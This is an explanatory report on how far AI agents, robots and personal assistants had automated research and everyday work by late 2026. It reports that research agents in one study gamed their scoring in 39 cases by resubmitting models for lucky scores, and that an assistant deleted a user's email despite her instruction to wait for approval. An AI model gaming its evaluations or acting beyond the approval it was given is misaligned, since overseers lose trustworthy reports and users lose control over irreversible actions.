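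Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found real data and used its whole budget in two days. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

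The results are good evidence about mid-2026 models, but METR's grades for AI evaluations designed by models suggest that models may be improving at this kind of judgement.

### Research with a score to raise

Agents do far better when they can measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. These included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme.

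For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not adjust its reasoning afterwards. Another copy of the model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and shared them with the other four.

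The score for one test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained model 0.7, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. That mean is zero if the fraction is zero on any test, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another.

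The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour and also worked on a test the agents had never seen, but the reductions were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of behaviour for which the researchers had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The comparison shows that agents can search through many more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the researchers' $150, but it does not show that agents have better ideas.

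Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents need a person to set their direction. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents can choose a method without help when a problem has good tests. But people had already chosen the harmful behaviours and built the tests, which was probably the harder part.

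The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating, and a more determined model might be harder to catch.

In an early trial on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten kinds of behaviour Sonnet was trying to fix.

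Many research questions have no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on such questions, an automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, experts noticed the errors because they had spent months on the same question. A company that automates thousands of studies will not have such an expert for each one.

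### Mathematics with a fixed budget

Mathematics has the best test, because a computer can check a proof. The mathematician writes the proof in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step is valid, no matter who wrote it or how.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without internet access.

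In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The two solutions cost $218 and $247.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget. The number of solved problems rose to five, at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three others in only some attempts and never solved the remaining 63.

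The test may underestimate what models can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians had checked the written proof by reading it and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

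By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a publication. The model's success rate could be higher, since OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, or lower, since some of the published proofs may be wrong.

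The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but checking the results will take much longer. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That leaves roughly 200 groups for mathematicians to check by reading.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but their problems were found within days, and more errors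 will probably turn up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A correct proof that nobody understands still settles whether a statement is true, but mathematicians can't learn a method from it, which is often what they want.

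Even when a proof is written in Lean, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement is the same as the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in its report on ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Without the first check, a model could prove a slightly different statement and no one would notice.

In September, OpenAI published its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean proof. The problem concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a prize of $1 million. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one. The mismatch therefore probably does not invalidate OpenAI's claim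 to have solved the problem, but the Lean check does not verify the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to understand.

Another prize problem concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, outsiders cannot check the proof, and the claim should count for very little.

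The manuscripts are nevertheless strong evidence that models can design and carry out mathematical research. Even if every result without a Lean proof turned out to be wrong, over 150 groups would remain. The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. According to Infobae, Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, because otherwise nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

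### Disputes over whose idea it was

Even when a result is correct, a report of it can overstate what the model did alone if the main idea came from somebody else. In the clearest example, an OpenAI manager wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that Bloom had not known about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

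Later disputes are less clear-cut. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. People had therefore done more of the work than OpenAI's announcement suggested. The proofs are no less valid for this, since mathematicians also build on each other's ideas.

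Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies it.

In a similar case in biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people chose the question and did much of the groundwork, so the case is closer to assisted research than to a discovery by a model alone.

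These disputes matter most for forecasts of unattended research. A company that wants a model to help its scientists may not care where an idea came from. But if models depend on people's recent ideas, progress will slow when fewer people do research.

### Why a laboratory is harder to automate than a proof

Success in mathematics may not carry over to laboratory science, because experiments give less reliable answers than a proof checker. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and a laboratory test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The test would confirm 24 true hypotheses and about 49 false ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent discoveries would be wrong. A proof checker accepts almost no false results, so a model with a 3% success rate can be useful in mathematics.

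Scientists can deal with this by repeating the test. A second, independent test of the 73 confirmed hypotheses would leave about 19 true and two false. But repeating tests takes more materials and time, and experiments are often slow. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods for each kind of behaviour, and each method took half an hour of training. If each test took a month, as it might with slow-growing cells or animals, trying 150 methods one after another would take more than 12 years.

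Robots can shorten this by running many experiments at once. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that people normally control over the internet. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process produces proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 interpreted the data and planned the next round. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds.

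According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best earlier result, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. A simple formula connects the two:

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

If both figures use the same comparison, the system found a mixture that produced more protein and cost about a quarter less per litre (0.60 × 1.27, or 76% of the earlier cost).

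This is the best evidence so far that a language model can design physical experiments and learn from the results. But the companies picked a problem that suited the system very well. Success was measured by a single number, and robots could measure it quickly and test thousands of mixtures in parallel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. Finding out whether a drug helps patients, for example, takes years, even with robots.

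Adam did the same kind of closed-loop work in 2009, with software written specifically for yeast genetics, whereas GPT-5 was a general model that OpenAI had not built for protein synthesis. Using a general model should make it much easier to automate another laboratory, if that laboratory has robots. Many experiments must still be done by hand, and robots remain poor at delicate work.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, sometimes used as evidence about AI in the laboratory, tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices complete a series of biology tasks. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. With about 75 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, though it was too small to rule one out. It measured help given to people who had never worked in a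 laboratory, so it can't show what a model could do with robots or how much it would help a trained scientist.

### Who did each step

People did different parts of the research in each of these cases.

| Case | Choosing the question | Designing | Running and analysing | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Agent | Agent | Authors of the original papers |
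| Chen and colleagues | The research team | Agent | Agent | Tests that the team had chosen |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Bloom | Model | Model | Proof checker |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Not disclosed | Model | Model | Proof checker for about 42% of the main results, people for the rest |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | The two companies | GPT-5 | Robots and GPT-5 | Measured cost and yield |

The undisclosed entry could be the most important one. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions the model answered, because those questions are very specific or go against what experts believed. They suspect the model came up with these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If they are right, models can already choose questions that specialists find interesting, at least in mathematics, where a model can generate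 many questions and keep the ones it can answer.

That would still be different from deciding what a laboratory should work on next year. A bad choice in mathematics wastes a few hours of computing. In a field where each project takes months and expensive equipment, somebody has to pick a few questions out of hundreds, and no published test has measured how well a model makes that choice.

### What the companies report about their own research

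The companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. These measures cover far more work than any outside study, but the companies choose the definitions and hold the data.

OpenAI's "research intern" claim is fairly modest, since it covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. Chen and colleagues' agents did this kind of work very well, and the failures Kirgis and colleagues found were on open-ended questions, which OpenAI's definition excludes. The claim is therefore plausible, but it gives little indication of whether the system could work without human direction.

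It is less clear how fast OpenAI's models are improving at real research tasks. In September, Ramez Naam read the company's data on these tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI later reported that success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled, which counts against his reading, although more than half of these tasks still end unfinished or wrong.

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so the figure doesn't measure unattended research. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and a model may overrate the contribution of others in the same family.

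Any share of this kind also depends on how the company counts tasks. If a project consists of 19 programming tasks and one decision about which result to pursue, Claude could lead all the programming, and so 95% of the tasks, even though the project could not have gone ahead without a person to make the decision. METR found that people still run the research at Anthropic. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as an effect of the rating, but it probably came from people delegating more well-defined work to Claude rather than from better choices about what to study.

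The companies' announcements can also be hard to verify. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company did not mention this in the 81-page system card. They also note that Anthropic supports its claims about self-improvement with Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. Their own study gives a reason for caution about such judgements, because one of the AI review tools the agents used recommended accepting early drafts, but human experts later rejected both papers.

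OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. People could still choose its questions, but it would have to detect when a study is going badly and start again. The agents in the shadowed NeurIPS projects failed to do this, though they had days and most of their budget left.

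## Robots and personal assistants in everyday use

Research agents do worst when nobody tells them that a study is going wrong. Most of the robots and assistants on sale at the end of 2026 have a person who can tell them when something is going wrong. For a robot, this is usually a technician or a remote employee. For an assistant, it is the owner, who approves actions on her phone. Sales have grown very fast in both markets, but sellers publish shipments and downloads far more readily than how often a person had to help.

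### Humanoid shipments and their buyers

Analysts disagree about how many humanoids (robots with two arms and a roughly human shape) makers shipped in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the market researcher IDC's.

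| Analyst | Units, first half of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Units from AgiBot, the largest maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 3.7 times | 8,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Almost 4 times | About 9,700 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times | Over 8,600 |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoid robots, but adds that nobody really knows the number. IDC gives the highest total of the three analysts but counts fewer AgiBot robots than Counterpoint does, so a looser definition of "humanoid" can't fully explain IDC's higher total. Even by the most cautious count, shipments almost quadrupled in a year.

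It is less clear what these robots are used for. Smart Analytics attributes more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint, however, expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, research and data production over the next five years, which implies that it hasn't yet. Both could be right if Smart Analytics counts entertainment as a commercial use. AgiBot's robots are used in hospitality and entertainment as well as in factories, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, a Croatian summary of Counterpoint's figures for 2025. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells widely to researchers, schools and consumers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

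Some buyers want a robot mainly for the data it records. This eases the circular problem Goldberg described, in which nobody deploys 100,000 robots until robots are useful. Counterpoint expects total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, and some of that demand comes from buyers who don't need a useful robot yet. However, robots that dance at trade fairs don't add to the data Goldberg was counting.

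American makers are far behind in volume. The consultancy Omdia estimated 150 to 500 robots each for Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla in 2025, while Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for almost 5% of 16,000 installations, or nearly 800. Installed robots may also do very little work. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not yet using its humanoids in any material way.

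Humanoids remain a small part of robotics. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, nine times the 60,000 humanoids that Smart Analytics expects for 2026. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat movements an engineer has programmed, and some humanoids also just repeat programmed movements. The same humanoid can perform a programmed dance, copy the movements of an operator in a headset, or run a vision-language-action model. Only the last of these uses is evidence for the forecasts, and shipment counts do not show how many humanoids are used that way.

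### Jobs in factories and warehouses

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid robot is repetitive. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's second humanoid took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robot had worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. The company gave a success rate above 99% for placing the parts. Its target was zero human interventions per shift, but that doesn't show how often staff stepped in.

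Since mid-2024, Agility's robot Digit has worked in a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO. It lifts plastic bins off wheeled robots and sets them on a conveyor. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved over 100,000 bins there, an average of about 280 per working day. A person who needed 15 seconds per bin would move 280 in 70 minutes. The average includes the slow early months, so Digit's current pace may be much higher.

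Digit works in an area closed to people, and Brooks expects this to remain normal. He forecasts that, without new kinds of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people through 2035. If he is right, they could take warehouse jobs within five years and still be unsuitable for a kitchen.

Neither job obviously needs a language model, since the parts and the bins hardly vary. Parcels vary more, and Figure has used its Helix system on them. In June 2025, it published an hour-long run, outside any customer's warehouse, in which a robot turned parcels so that a scanner could read their labels. The robot took about four seconds per parcel and got the label right about 95% of the time. At that rate, it handles nearly 900 parcels an hour and gets one wrong about every 80 seconds. Ambi's parcel sorters need help only a few times an hour. The tasks differ, so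 these rates aren't directly comparable, but a warehouse manager would have to pay somebody to deal with the mistakes in either case.

The makers supplied all these results, and all of them are about a year old or more. Current robots may do better.

### Robots at home

Most household robots are vacuum cleaners, which navigate with conventional mapping software. The first humanoid robots for the home rely partly on human operators. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely and sees the home through its cameras. Joanna Stern, a columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, tried NEO before the launch. An employee controlled it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

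1X says openly that its employees operate the robot remotely for some chores, and the recordings help to train it. The buyer gets the chore done either way, but a chore done by remote control is not evidence that a model can do it. Someone watching the robot could not tell whether an employee or a model was controlling it.

### Waymo's San Francisco outage

Waymo's driverless taxis show how automated machines can rely on human help that people may not see. They are only an analogy, because they aren't an example of a language model running a robot. But they operate in public and in large numbers, and problems on one Saturday made their human help visible.

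On 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo built its cars to follow the local rule, which is to treat a dark junction as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. By Waymo's own count, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its plan is safe before it goes. In the explanation that Brooks quotes, Waymo said that the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion. Lines of stationary taxis blocked busy junctions, and Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area.

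Brooks infers that Waymo had too few people on duty. The company did not disclose the number, but a rough calculation makes his inference plausible. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can handle the resulting 100 requests an hour. If a power outage then makes each car ask every six minutes, there are 10,000 requests an hour, which take about 167 people to answer. The average rate of requests in a normal week is therefore a poor guide to how many people the system depends on, because cars in the same city run into the same trouble at the same time.

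A passenger can honestly mistake a supervised taxi for an unattended one, because the remote help is hard to notice. If a taxi needs help on one ride in 50, someone who takes ten rides has an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. When it does happen, the car just waits a little longer at a junction while a person in another building responds. The company doesn't have to show passengers how often the taxi needs help.

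Some of the help is more basic than a confirmation, such as closing a car door that a passenger left open. Brooks describes an app called Honk through which Waymo pays people about $20 to fix small problems like this in person. He has seen unacknowledged human help often enough that his yearly scorecard has a category for forecasts that seem to have come true while people the company never mentions do part of the work.

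Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Brooks calls the confirmation request a debugging feature that Waymo should have stopped needing before it deployed so many cars. A more charitable reading is that companies normally phase out supervision gradually, checking every doubtful case of a given kind until they have enough data to stop. Robots would then work unattended in common situations first and in rare ones last.

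### Four assistants and what they may do alone

Unlike older chatbots, the personal assistants launched in 2026 keep running after the user closes the app. OpenClaw, the first to attract wide attention, is free software that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Republic World's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Into The 'Do-it-for-me' Era* reports that Nvidia's chief executive called it "the next ChatGPT moment" and that OpenAI hired talent behind it. It also comes with security warnings, according to CIO Dive.

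In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email although she had told it to wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the program had condensed its record of the conversation to fit the context window and dropped her instruction in the process. A rule in the harness that blocked deletion would have worked even after the model lost her instruction.

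The large companies put more of their rules outside the model. Meta's Muse, which went on sale to American adults on 8 September, runs on its own computer in the cloud next to a second agent called Sentinel. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, so an action prompted by planted text still has to pass a separate check. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can also limit a permission to one shop, one transaction or a period of time.

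OpenAI's agents, called Dots, followed later in September. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* explains that a Dot without a task looks through the connected apps for things to do, using only read-only tools. In OpenAI's example, a Dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the user had agreed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026), users can choose which actions a Dot may take alone, which it must ask about and which it may never take.

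Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened to a waiting list on 21 October, has the strictest rules on money. It will not trade shares or move funds between accounts even if the user tells it to, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet*. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reports that it needs the user's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file. Other actions depend on a classifier, a second model that sorts them into safe and unsafe.

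| Assistant | May do alone | Needs approval | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Whatever the owner's settings allow | Depends on the owner's settings | Software free; the owner pays for the model |
| Muse | Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised | Sensitive actions such as emails and purchases | Free, $20 or $100 |
| Dots | Read-only research, and whatever the rules allow | Actions that OpenAI's or the user's rules reserve | From $100 |
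| Claude Duet | Briefings, checks of connected accounts, actions that the classifier passes | Messages, payments, signatures, deletions | From $20 |

Kiplinger gives the same starting prices for Dots and Duet. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that Duet checks a user's accounts only every few hours, because constant checking would use up the subscription's limits much faster. Meta hopes to earn its money from transactions instead, and Mark Zuckerberg expects to take a small fee from them, according to International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. Meta would then earn more when Muse buys something than when it advises against buying.

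With the usual settings, the assistant in the flight example would still stop at step 5. These products do a lot of reading and preparation unattended, but their makers require the user's approval for most actions that are hard to undo. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on whether users read what they approve.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start to do it by reflex. Suppose an assistant gets one purchase in 50 wrong. A user who reads each request and catches 90% of the mistakes lets through one bad purchase in 500, which is better than the one in 300 that the traveller could accept. If she approves requests without thinking and catches only 20% of the mistakes, about one in 60 gets through. More requests for approval can therefore make an assistant less safe, so it helps to ask only about the payments and messages that matter.

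Users can usually loosen the approval settings. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has three modes, ranging from manual approval of each action to automatic approval. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* recommends the manual mode for purchases, messages and anything else that is hard to undo. The college also reminds its staff and students that they are responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf.

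Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, citing security and customer experience, while Walmart, Best Buy and Sephora have agreed to work with it. Even with better models, Gates's forecast that people won't need different apps for different tasks would still depend partly on agreements like these.

### What people ask assistants to do

The largest study of personal agents comes from Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions. Productivity and workflow (including editing documents and managing email) made up 36% of requests for the agent to act, and learning and research made up another 21%. Shopping and travel, the errands shown in most advertisements, had smaller shares. About 55% of the requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational.

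The study counts the requests people made, but doesn't measure how many the agent completed or whether users would have preferred to do the tasks themselves. Much of the use also resembles what chatbots already did, such as summarising a page, so the numbers are better evidence that people are interested in agents than that they delegate errands to them.

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy has the best data on how often people intervene in an agent's work, though it mostly covers programmers. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong.

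That is a sensible way to supervise code, because a programmer can undo a bad change. It works less well for an email, which has already been sent by the time anybody objects. Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls and that 0.8% were irreversible. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. The estimates rely on Claude's classification of the text of the calls, which doesn't show whether somebody checked the result afterwards. Still, the low share of irreversible actions is consistent with the design of the consumer products.

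People also take up agents much more slowly than chatbots. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, 81% had tried a chatbot in their research, but only 20% had adopted an agent that writes and runs analysis code. Part of the gap exists because people try more tools than they adopt. But these researchers write code for a living and their work is easy to check on a screen, so one would expect them to adopt agents before the general public does.

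### Downloads, testimonials and the errands nobody reports

Public evidence on the use of the 2026 assistants is mainly download counts and anecdotes. Muse passed an estimated 3.4 million downloads in about two and a half weeks, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. That is a very fast start, but even if every download was by a different person, it equals little more than 1% of American adults. Many people also install a free app and soon stop using it, and Suleyman's forecast that everybody will have an assistant by September 2028 depends on continued use.

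Anecdotes about AI assistants are mostly about money and tedious phone calls. In ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), users credit Muse with cancelling forgotten subscriptions, negotiating a cheaper internet connection and dealing with unpaid parking tickets. A Meta executive says that small businesses report saving one to three hours a day. Some of this is surely true, but customers who saved nothing have little reason to report it, and Meta chose which reports to pass on.

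Early users also differ from most people. Perplexity found that people in richer countries and in fields such as technology, finance and academia were more likely to adopt its agent. In a survey of 1,500 American consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, 58% said they would not give their passwords to any AI agent, and only 8% would trust Meta with them. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Even so, the errands that enthusiasts delegate in the first month are a poor guide to how a cautious majority will use agents in the third year.

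An assistant's failures are harder to see than its successes. A user whose assistant cuts $85 a month from her cable bill tells her friends, but she may never find out that it booked the second-best flight. Companies admit some weaknesses, and these admissions deserve more weight than the testimonials because they cost the companies sales. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports Anthropic's statement that Duet can misjudge what is urgent and is less good at personal errands such as booking tickets. Rebooking the flight to Lisbon is one such errand. Users also can't yet watch Duet's browser while it works, so they have to judge it by its own description of what it plans to do.

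Muse keeps a complete record of its actions for each user, so Meta could report what share of proposed purchases people refuse and what share they later return. Those figures would be much better evidence of whether an assistant can shop alone than its App Store ranking.

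## Agents inside companies

Companies have a stronger reason than private users to hand work to agents, and economists track their use of AI more closely. AI is spreading fast in companies, but mostly as a tool that helps employees with particular tasks, and agents that perform a whole function are still rare. Software development has gone furthest. At some firms AI now writes most of the code, and output is limited by how much people can review and release.

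### What counts as using AI

Estimates of the share of companies that use AI range from 22% to almost 90% in surveys from 2026, depending on who answered and what the survey counted.

The US Census Bureau's survey, which has the most representative sample, asks employers of all sizes whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The question used to be about AI "in producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has covered any business function, so a plumber who has ChatGPT draft an advertisement now counts (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). At the end of July 2026, 22% of employers reported using AI, four percentage points more than at the start of the year (Tran, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

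Older figures can't be compared with newer ones because the wording of the question changed. Late in 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that business adoption had stalled, because the employment-weighted share on the old question had slipped to 11%. The share measured by the new question has grown since then, so either the stall ended or the old question had missed some of firms' AI use.

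The headline Census figure also counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

Other surveys give higher figures. The New York Fed asked firms in its region about the past six months, so its results, published in Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), include companies that tried AI in spring and then stopped. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's own training programme for small businesses, who are unlikely to be typical owners. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) summarises a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. The highest figure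 comes from McKinsey's online survey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026). More than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

| Reported by | Who answered | What counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran | US employers of all sizes | Any business function, past two weeks | 22% |
| Liberty Street Economics | Firms in New York and northern New Jersey | Business processes, past six months, excluding use only for search | 61% of service firms, 51% of manufacturers |
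| @IT | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any AI technology | 69% |
| The Tribune | Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme | Use of AI in the business | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Saying that a company uses AI is a far weaker claim than saying that an agent performs one of its functions. The Census Bureau asked firms more detailed questions about their AI use between November and February. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of AI-using firms use it in one to three functions, most often sales and marketing. The most common task for generative AI is writing or editing.

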